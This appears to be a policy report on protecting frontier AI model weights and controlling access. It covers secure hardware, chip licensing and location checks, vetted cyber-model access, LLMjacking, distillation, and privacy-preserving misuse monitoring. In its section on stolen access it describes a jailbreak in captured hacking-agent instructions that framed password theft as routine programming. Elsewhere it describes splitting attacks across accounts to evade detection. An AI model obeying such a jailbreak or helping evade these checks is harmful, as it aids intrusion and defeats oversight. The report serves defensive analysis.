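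A firmware fix can take months to reach every machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives release dates for fixes to one SEV-SNP flaw that run from 30 June 2025 to 2 February 2026, depending on the product. In its February 2026 bulletin on other flaws in its server processors, AMD (2026) tells customers to get the update from the company that made their machine. That company has to adapt and test the update, and the site then has to find a time to restart the server. At an isolated site, somebody must also bring the update in. A site could not meet RAND's seven-day limit for critical patches if the server's maker took a month.

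The delay matters more as the number of sites grows. Suppose a developer has 40 sites, and each has a 95% chance of installing a fix within 30 days, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 have done so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average two are still exposed. The developer can refuse keys to machines with old firmware, but those sites then lose access to the model, even if the server's manufacturer caused the delay. A site that wants to steal the weights can also delay the fix deliberately and blame the manufacturer.

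### The secure weight module

TEEs are hard to secure partly because they are built into general-purpose processors, which have to run whatever program their owner chooses. Gekker and colleagues write that even the best arrangement relies on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights. In July 2026 they proposed an alternative called the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights, run the model and do little else. They expect a complete module to be several years from production.

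The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Its circuits would perform only the operations a language model needs to produce an answer. An ordinary GPU can copy data from any part of its memory to any other, because programs need to do this. In the module, the weights would be kept in memory that can be written only once, separate from the user's text and the calculations. Fixed connections would carry the weights to the multiplying circuits, with no route to the output. A second circuit would check for invalid operations and raise an alarm if it found any.

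Because the device has so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that no input can make it output its weights. Such a proof is unrealistic for a commercial processor with billions of transistors and a long list of instructions. But the proof would cover only the design, and an attacker has the actual chip, which gives off heat and radio signals and may differ from the design if someone tampered with it at the factory.

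Gekker and colleagues also want the module to return as little as possible, such as the most likely next tokens without the probability of every token. If a model chooses among 128,000 possible tokens, the chosen one carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. A full list of probabilities, at 16 bits each, takes about two million. If a hidden flaw let an attacker send the weights out through the answers at 100 tokens per second, a terabyte would take about 11 hours with full lists and 149 years with the chosen tokens alone. A service answering 1,000 users at once could still leak a terabyte through its tokens in 54 days, so the module would also need a limit on total output. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers.

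**The casing** has to withstand the physical attacks that chip makers now exclude. It would contain sensors that detect intrusion and would erase its secrets when they trigger, like the modules that protect bank PINs. The current US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with hostile states in mind, so Gekker and colleagues call for a tougher one that also covers leaks through power use and electromagnetic signals. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance at this level would take 18 months to four years to develop. A project that began in July 2026 would finish between January 2028 and July 2030. Developers would still have to combine the casing with a fast AI chip.

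Erasing a terabyte of weights takes longer than breaking a seal, so a designer could store the weights encrypted and keep only the key in memory that loses its contents instantly. The weights would still need protection while in use, so the chip that does the multiplication would also have to decrypt them internally. A false alarm would erase the key and leave the site without a model until the developer restored the key or sent another module. Banks can restore a payment module from key shares held by their own officers, but a developer could not let a customer's officers do that without giving them a way to decrypt the weights.

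The target is a speed loss of less than 10%. At 10%, a site would need about 111 modules to do the work of 100 unprotected ones. Gekker and colleagues expect security features to reduce speed less than the difficulty of designing a good AI chip will. The module would have to compete with NVIDIA's processors, which NVIDIA has improved over many generations and which already lose only a few percent in protected mode with the right software. A developer who paid for the module would be paying mainly for resistance to physical attack.

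A module that receives its weights over a network also needs a signing key to prove what it is, and a thief who extracted that key could impersonate the module. A developer could avoid this danger by loading the weights at its own premises and shipping the sealed module, so that no later request from the site could obtain them. But if the module's store accepts data only once, every new version of the model requires another shipment. Fixed circuits may also be unable to run a future model with a different design, and a serious flaw in them could force the developer to replace every module.

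### Weights fixed in silicon

A manufacturer can go further and build the weights into the chip. In one long-established kind of read-only memory, the factory sets each bit by making or omitting a tiny connection. A chip built this way for a single model needs no weight file and no key to decrypt one. Software can't change the weights, and an interposer on the memory wires can't read them because they never travel along those wires.

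Fixing the weights in the chips also makes copies much easier to track. If the factory made 500 sets of chips, there are 500 copies, and a customer that returns its set has returned its copy, as long as nobody has read the weights out of the chips. With ordinary files, a developer can never be sure that a customer hasn't kept a copy.

Somebody with a laboratory may be able to read the weights from a chip that has them built into its structure. Specialists have recovered programs from the read-only memory of older chips by removing layers and photographing the connections. The much smaller features of a modern chip would make this slower and more expensive, but a state would have the money, and the owner of a chip can take years over it. Unlike a secure weight module, such a chip can't erase its weights when an intruder is detected, because they are part of its physical structure.

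The factory is another weak point, because making the chips requires a design that contains every weight. The security of the weights therefore depends on the factory's engineers and computers as well as the developer's own. A developer that doesn't own a chip factory would have to give another company a full copy of its weights.

Model size is also a practical limit. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at 4 bits each, come to 11.2 trillion bits. NVIDIA's B200 has 208 billion transistors, so if each bit needed one transistor, storing the model would take about 54 chips of that size before adding any circuits for calculation. Smaller models are a much better fit, particularly in devices that do one job for years.

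| | TEE on an ordinary server | Secure weight module | Weights fixed in silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a new version | Send a new encrypted file | Load it again, or send a new module if the store works only once | Manufacture new chips |
| Others who could see readable weights | Nobody, if the hardware holds | Nobody, if the developer loads the module itself | The chip factory |
| Response to tampering | Usually none | Erases its secrets | Can stop running, but the weights remain |
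| Main physical weakness | Wires between processor and memory | Casing and sensors | Connections that a laboratory can photograph |

Frequent updates are the hardest requirement to meet when weights are fixed in a chip. Making a new chip takes months, and a developer may need to replace its model sooner, for instance if users find a way to make it give dangerous answers. The developer can add filters around the chip, but a site operator that controls those filters can remove them.

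A designer could try to combine the two approaches by fixing most of the weights in the chip's wiring and keeping a small, essential share in memory that the chip can erase. A thief who photographed the wiring would get an incomplete model, and the developer could change some of the model's behaviour without making new chips. The protection would depend on how hard it is to reconstruct the missing share from the rest, as it does with the software locks that withhold 5% of a model's weights.

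## Chips that need permission to run

A key broker can refuse to unlock a particular copy of a model, but a thief who has extracted the decrypted weights can run them on any suitable chips. Some researchers therefore want the chips to need permission. If every powerful AI chip stopped working without regular approval, the thief would have to obtain approved chips as well as the weights. Most people working on the idea want to keep American chips out of China or limit the training of dangerous models, so they have written less about protecting weights that already exist.

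### An allowance that runs out

Two reports from 2024 introduced offline licensing, under which an AI chip works only while it has an unused allowance. Onni Aarne and colleagues wrote one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote the other at RAND. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the proposal into a detailed design that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small file that a courier can bring on a disk, so the method also works on isolated networks.

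The maker stores the licence issuer's public key in the chip's firmware. The issuer, for example a regulator, keeps the matching private key and signs licences with it. Each licence contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number and an allowance. The chip then works through these steps:

1. At start-up, it checks that its firmware has the maker's signature and is not an outdated version without the lock.
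2. It looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own identity number, and a serial number higher than any it has used before.
3. If it finds none, it refuses to calculate and asks for a new licence.
4. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 2.

The signature prevents forgery, the identity number stops an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the serial number stops them from using it twice.

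Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, and the sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, that lasts 7.7 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other quantities a chip could count, such as energy or data moved to memory, and describes slowing a chip instead of stopping it. A chip that cut its memory speed to a tenth would produce text at roughly a tenth of the usual rate.

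Suppose a ministry has 64 chips and the issuer gives each a licence for 720 hours, or 30 days of continuous work. After the chips have all run continuously for ten days, the issuer learns that the ministry is running a stolen model and stops issuing licences. Each chip has 480 hours left, so the ministry can still use 64 × 480 = 30,720 chip-hours, which last 20 days at full load. But if the meter counts only working hours and keeps its reading while a chip is off, the ministry can run eight chips at a time and make the same hours last 160 days. A lease that ends on a fixed date can't be stretched this way.

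In Petrie's simplest design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when someone switches it off. The ministry therefore can't save up hours by turning chips off, and a thief who unplugs a chip gets one that won't run without another licence. However, an ordinary restart on day ten also wastes the remaining 480 approved hours per chip. Shorter licences would waste less, but the chip needs tamper-resistant memory to record each one, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence permanently used up one bit and a chip had 100, it could accept monthly licences for about eight years or daily ones for 100 days.

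An owner could also stockpile licences to prepare for a refusal. Petrie suggests that the issuer demand signed proof from the chips that they have used their old licences before it sends more.

Even a perfect licence would protect a model only indirectly. The meter counts work without identifying the model, so a licensed chip will also run stolen weights. Licensing stops a thief only if the thief never had licensed chips, or if the issuer finds out about the theft and refuses the next licence.

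### What signal delay can prove

An issuer that refuses licences to chips in certain countries has to know where the chips are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* identified signal delay as the most promising way to find out. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip.

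No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds places the chip within

d ≤ 300 × t / 2 = 150t km

of the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,500 km away, and an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

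A reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes both cities. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. An owner can always add delay but can't reduce it below the limit set by the speed of light, so delay can prove that a chip is near a server but never that it is far from one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst when a measurement can't rule out a forbidden place, though this would also penalise honest owners with poor connections.

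With several servers, the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the network would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for NVIDIA's H100.

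Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use a private fibre line to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against systems that convert delay to distance using typical internet speeds. For example, a system might assume 60 km for each millisecond of round trip, because ordinary internet routes are indirect. The figure for a direct fibre line is about 100 km, so a chip 1,000 km away would respond in 10 milliseconds and appear to be within 600 km. The trick doesn't work against the 150 km rule, but that rule gives larger circles.

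Neither rule helps if an attacker extracts the chip's private key, as researchers have done with server processors. A small computer holding the key near the landmark server can then answer quickly enough to pass the location check, wherever the attacker uses the chip.

The method also can't reach a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or running on an isolated government network. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Someone with stolen weights could rent approved chips in an approved building and run the model there from another country.

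Inspectors can cover some of these gaps, but people can deceive them too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. As one alternative, Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest US embassy or a similar office.

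### A supervisor sealed in with the chip

A licence meter and a location check can't detect what a chip is calculating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device that could. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses.

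The guarantee processor can produce signed reports for the owner to show to others, or it can enforce rules. A rule might require a current licence for very large calculations, or stop the chip if it can't prove that it is near a landmark server. Petrie and colleagues would let different parties set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to several states jointly. To keep the rules current, the processor could, for example, block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months.

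Rival states would have to trust the same device, so the designers want to publish the whole design for inspection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor and enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them.

For a developer with copies of a model at many sites, the most useful rule would be to encrypt weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved FlexHEG devices can decrypt them. The developer could also require those devices to run the model with its safety filters in place. Unlike the secure weight module, which has fixed circuits, a FlexHEG adds a programmable supervisor to a general-purpose AI chip. This makes it easier to adapt but gives attackers more software to study.

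**Model locking** applies this encryption from the start of training. With ordinary key release, the developer has a readable file before encrypting it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which weights leave the training chips only in encrypted form. Researchers can train and test the model on those chips, but nobody can run it elsewhere until an overseer, such as a regulator or a group of safety evaluators, grants a key. The system could also require several overseers to agree.

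No employee would then have a readable file to leak or leave on a laptop, which would remove one of the hardest custody problems. But training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and technicians replace the ones that fail. Every replacement needs access to the encrypted data, so an attacker might get that access by supplying a compromised chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that model locking doesn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own chips.

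### What exists in December 2026

Some of the necessary parts are already in use. Intel sells licences that unlock extra features in some of its server processors, through its Intel On Demand programme. NVIDIA's H100 checks its firmware's signature at start-up and has protection against a return to older versions. Petrie concluded from the public documentation that the H100 could probably support offline licensing within a year, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against old firmware is probably too weak and that new chips could be needed. FlexHEGs and model locking are still proposals.

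NVIDIA has released software that reports on chips without controlling them. The chips' owner installs the program, Fleet Intelligence, which has been available to all NVIDIA's data-centre customers since May 2026. It collects signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to NVIDIA, which checks that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* relays a Reuters report that the software estimates which country a chip is in, partly from the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA publishes the source code and says the program only reads data. The signed evidence is available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the service can't verify an H100 in this way.

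On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. More than 100,000 GPUs already use it, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is about as many as a leading developer might use to train one model. NVIDIA has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

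Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

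The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that Commerce can choose from several methods, including delay checks and "periodic" inspections, but objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first. The Act does not require chips to have permission to run.

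Chip makers' public doubts about feasibility are now less convincing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing (relayed in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Eight months after the association's statement, NVIDIA announced its own requirement.

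### Objections and replies

NVIDIA's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A circuit that can stop a chip creates a new target for attackers. Someone who stole the issuer's private key could license any number of smuggled chips, and someone who disabled the issuer's systems could leave hospitals without working chips once their allowances ran out. Designers can reduce both dangers by requiring several signatures on each licence and letting sites store some licences in advance, although a site could then keep running its chips on stored licences after the issuer refused new ones.

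Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids one, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring one. Neither claim defends offline licensing, which is meant to stop chips that lack a licence. More broadly, CNAS (2024) notes that iPhones use similar hardware to block unauthorised apps and that Google uses it to check the chips in its data centres. These examples show that the engineering can work at scale, but Google controls the checks on its own chips, whereas a licence would let an outsider control chips that someone else owns.

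**Buyers' trust** is already under strain. China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA for questioning about the verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the latest US rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but said it would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. Petrie argues that licensing could even increase sales, because governments might allow exports they would otherwise ban. That argument is most persuasive where buyers have no good alternative to American chips.

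**Old and foreign chips** are a more serious problem for protecting weights than for preventing the training of new leading models. Makers could add licensing to some older chips through firmware, but owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Chips from makers outside the scheme would remain unrestricted. That gap may be tolerable if the aim is to prevent training, since a few thousand uncontrolled chips are not enough to train a leading model, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Three servers with eight H100s each have about 1.9 terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights.

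*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to run some 200 copies of Kimi K3 at 24 chips per copy. With offline licensing, smuggled chips would stop working when their licences ran out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends such firmware controls as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat a firmware lock, but expects them to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That difficulty would be less of an obstacle to a thief with a stolen model, who would need to unlock only 24 chips to run a copy of that size.

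It is also hard to **tell permitted work from forbidden work**. Counts of energy and memory traffic may help distinguish training a model from running one, but translating a letter and planning a cyberattack can produce much the same counts. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that users could get around a limit on total calculation by splitting a large job into pieces that each stay below it. Some designers would instead limit how many chips can work together, but any limit loose enough for ordinary business would allow the 24 chips that a stolen model needs.

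A FlexHEG could in principle compare the weights it loads with a list of stolen models. A thief could defeat a simple hash comparison by slightly altering one weight, which would barely change the model's answers. A chip that ran only approved models would block the altered copy, but everyone who trained or adjusted a model would need approval before running it.

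## Controlling who may query an authorised copy, and for what

Even when a model is running lawfully and its weights are safe, people can misuse it by asking it questions. A stranger might use a stolen password, a paying customer might want help with a crime, and a rival might collect enough answers to train its own model. To prevent this, somebody has to check the requests.

### One request, from login to log

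A security analyst at a bank might want a model to write a working attack on a newly published software flaw, to test whether the bank's systems are safe. OpenAI offers this kind of help through Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. An OpenAI help page explains what the analyst needs before such a request will succeed.

The service first checks identity. The analyst's program sends an access key, a long secret string that belongs to one of the bank's projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security work, the request must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so a thief who copies the key can't use it from another network.

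The next check, entitlement, determines what this identity may do. A request gets reduced refusals only if OpenAI has approved the bank, the bank's administrator has switched them on for the project, and the request specifies them. The setting is off by default, so the bank's other requests are subject to the usual refusals.

Next, a program called a classifier, often a small AI model, checks the prompt for forbidden purposes. OpenAI's approval relaxes this check without removing it. A rate limit then caps how many requests or tokens the account can use per minute or per day, which also limits the bill if somebody steals the key.

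A second classifier can check the model's answer before the analyst sees it and catch harmful text that a harmless-looking prompt produced. Finally, the service writes a log. According to its developer guide, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' results.

When OpenAI serves the model, all these checks run on machines that the analyst can't touch. When the model runs at a customer's site, the customer becomes responsible for most of them.

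| Check | Developer serves the model | Customer serves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer verifies the key or login | Customer's own staff directory |
| Entitlement | Developer's list of approved customers and projects | Customer's administrator, within the contract |
| Content | Developer's classifiers | A filter the customer can remove, unless it runs inside the TEE |
| Rate limit | Developer | Customer, unless the program in the TEE does the counting |
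| Log | Developer, unless it has agreed to keep nothing | Customer |

It makes sense for the bank to check identities, because it knows its staff better than the developer does. A site is less suited to checking the content of queries, because the site itself may be breaking the rules. The developer can instead build a content filter into the program that runs inside the TEE and have the key broker withhold the keys from any program without it.

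### Stolen access

Running a large model costs money, and developers ban people who use their models for crime. Criminals can avoid both the expense and the bans by using somebody else's access. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after "large language model".

In summer 2026 the security company Symantec ran a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys, and searches for exposed configuration files, so the figure shows how widely people are looking for such servers, not how many thefts succeed.

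One group sent the decoy the full instructions for an automated hacking agent. The instructions listed about 74 tools and told the model to find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. They included a jailbreak, text meant to stop a model from refusing, which described reading files of passwords and keys as ordinary programming work. The decoy only recorded the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how far a real model would have followed them.

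Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy, set up by a researcher, that drew similar traffic. It received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of which were attempts to find or exploit AI systems. In the final week, there were 175 attempts to hijack the model.

Real servers are often just as exposed. Ollama, a popular program for running models on local hardware, requires no password by default. The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers in more than 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. Sysdig once estimated that, in the worst case, hijacked access to a paid service could cost a victim $46,000 a day.

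Criminals also resell access to the developers' own services. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google's researchers found sellers offering models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account, so banning accounts one at a time does little to stop the trade. Other groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there, which developers can't prevent by checking logins.

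**Closing exposed endpoints** is the simplest defence. An endpoint is a network address where a program accepts requests. Pillar Security, which traced one marketplace for stolen access, recommends requiring valid credentials at every endpoint that leads to a language model. A bank, for example, can also keep its model on an internal network that outsiders can't reach.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If the key expires after an hour, the thief can use it for an hour at most, rather than possibly a year with a key valid that long. But a thief who controls the machine that fetches new keys will receive those too.

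**Binding a login to a device** makes copied credentials useless. The analyst's laptop holds a private key in a security chip and uses it to sign a fresh random number at each login, much as a TEE does for a key broker. An attacker then has to work through the laptop itself. These logins can also resist phishing, in which a false website tricks someone into entering a password, because the signature is valid only for the real site. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required phishing-resistant protection from 1 June for individuals using the company's most permissive models. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system had this protection.

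An attacker who takes over the analyst's computer after the analyst logs in will pass all these checks. The developer or the bank can then detect the theft only from unusual requests, so somebody must be able to examine the requests.

### Restricted access to dangerous capabilities

A criminal could send exactly the same request for attack code as the analyst, so a classifier that reads only the text must either help both or refuse both. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore give only vetted people access to their most dangerous capabilities.

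OpenAI's May 2026 announcement includes sample answers that show how vetting users changes what a model will do for them. When a user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for approved defenders wrote the attack and instructions for using it. Asked to try the attack on a live website, the defenders' version also refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and tested the tool on a deliberately vulnerable local service. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. The company expects to widen access as it becomes better at judging who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

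Daybreak has since replaced that programme, and its rules are stricter for the more dangerous tools. Adults can apply as individuals for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but Daybreak Red is open only to approved organisations. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. Applicants may have to prove their identity and describe their organisation, their defensive work and the account they plan to use. OpenAI says buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or offer it to their own customers.

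In April 2026 Anthropic gave a short list of organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. SecurityWeek reports that members receiving later Mythos models must protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. Anthropic now offers the newest version to vetted security teams and life scientists through verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

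Another way to offer Mythos is to limit what customers can use it on. The Claude Security plugin lets eligible business customers use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in code repositories they have connected and authorised it to examine. A thief with a customer's login could scan only that customer's code, which is still valuable but much less so than unrestricted use of the model.

Governments have also influenced who gets access. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations in June 2026, after the US government told it that it could. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that vetting also gives developers power, since they help decide which security companies can work with the best tools. A small firm that fails the vetting has to compete with rivals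 that passed.

The known failures of Anthropic's restrictions came through suppliers. The contractors at data-labelling firms who used a misappropriated key to run Mythos Preview had not been through Glasswing's vetting. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April Anthropic also said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model through a supplier's systems. This may have been the same breach, and Anthropic had not then confirmed the report's details. Vetting customers carefully does little good if a supplier's staff can reach the same model another way. There is less evidence about how well the vetting itself works. OpenAI's help page does not give figures for how many applicants the company rejects or how many approved users later break the rules.

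### Copying a model through its answers

A customer with valid credentials who asks only harmless questions can still train a rival model on the answers without the developer's permission. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

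| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that steer around politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and the use of tools |

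Rate limits are a weak defence against so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 each. If each account could send 100 requests a day, which a busy programmer might need, they could finish in a week. Cutting the limit to ten a day would extend this to a little over two months but make the service useless for many honest customers.

Anthropic instead looked for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. For example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary on its own, but is suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The companies bought access through resellers that hid this traffic among other customers' requests, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released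 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but it has not published this evidence. It has a commercial interest in the accusation and used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. The accounts in this case were illicit because they broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

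The developer can't solve the problem by making answers less informative, because a correct program that a customer has paid for is also a good training example. It can hide the model's reasoning, but this makes answers harder for honest users to check and has only a limited effect. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers, but has given no results.

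A bank that runs the model on its own premises wouldn't need fraudulent accounts. If it normally sends a million requests a day, it could collect 16 million answers in 16 days without an unusual rise in traffic. A counter inside the TEE could cap the total number of requests, but a program would have to read them to distinguish those made to collect training data from those made for customer service.

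### Looking for misuse without reading everyone's prompts

Many of the worst uses can be detected only by looking at several requests together. An attacker can split a break-in into small tasks that each look like routine programming and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Banks, law firms and hospitals often can't accept this, because their own rules restrict who may see such data. In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems meant to detect these patterns without letting their staff read the prompts.

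OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in its own storage, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests. If they find any, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity. If there were, for example, 16 categories and four severity levels, staff would receive one of 64 possible signals, which would carry at most 6 bits of information, far too little to contain a client's file.

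Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, planned for release in phases in autumn 2026. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic. The systems look for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, temporarily giving up the stored data that it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

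Both systems should help when an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials, since the bank wants to know. They differ more when the customer is the offender. Anthropic's announcement describes warnings that go directly to the customer, and a ministry deliberately breaking the rules would ignore them. OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether to act against the account, but it has to judge from a label and can see the evidence only if the customer chooses to share it. A wrongly accused customer may have to reveal confidential prompts to clear its name.

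OpenAI has also kept some exceptions to zero retention. Under its guide for programmers, it may withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It may then store encrypted logs itself and exclude them from human review unless the law requires such review. It may also let staff read requests that its classifiers have flagged if this is necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Images that may show child sexual abuse go to manual review whatever the customer's settings.

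### Checks inside the protected hardware

A TEE on a customer's premises can hide the prompts from the developer completely. The developer must then run its checks inside the TEE or accept that it can't see misuse by an authorised site. But a filter inside the TEE can read every prompt, so the customer needs some assurance that the filter isn't sending them to the developer.

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built CORDE, a system that could provide this assurance (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026). One TEE runs the model and another keeps a log. Before any information derived from a user's prompt leaves the first TEE, the program must log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason for sending it. It sends the information only after the log confirms the entry. The user can read the entries at any time.

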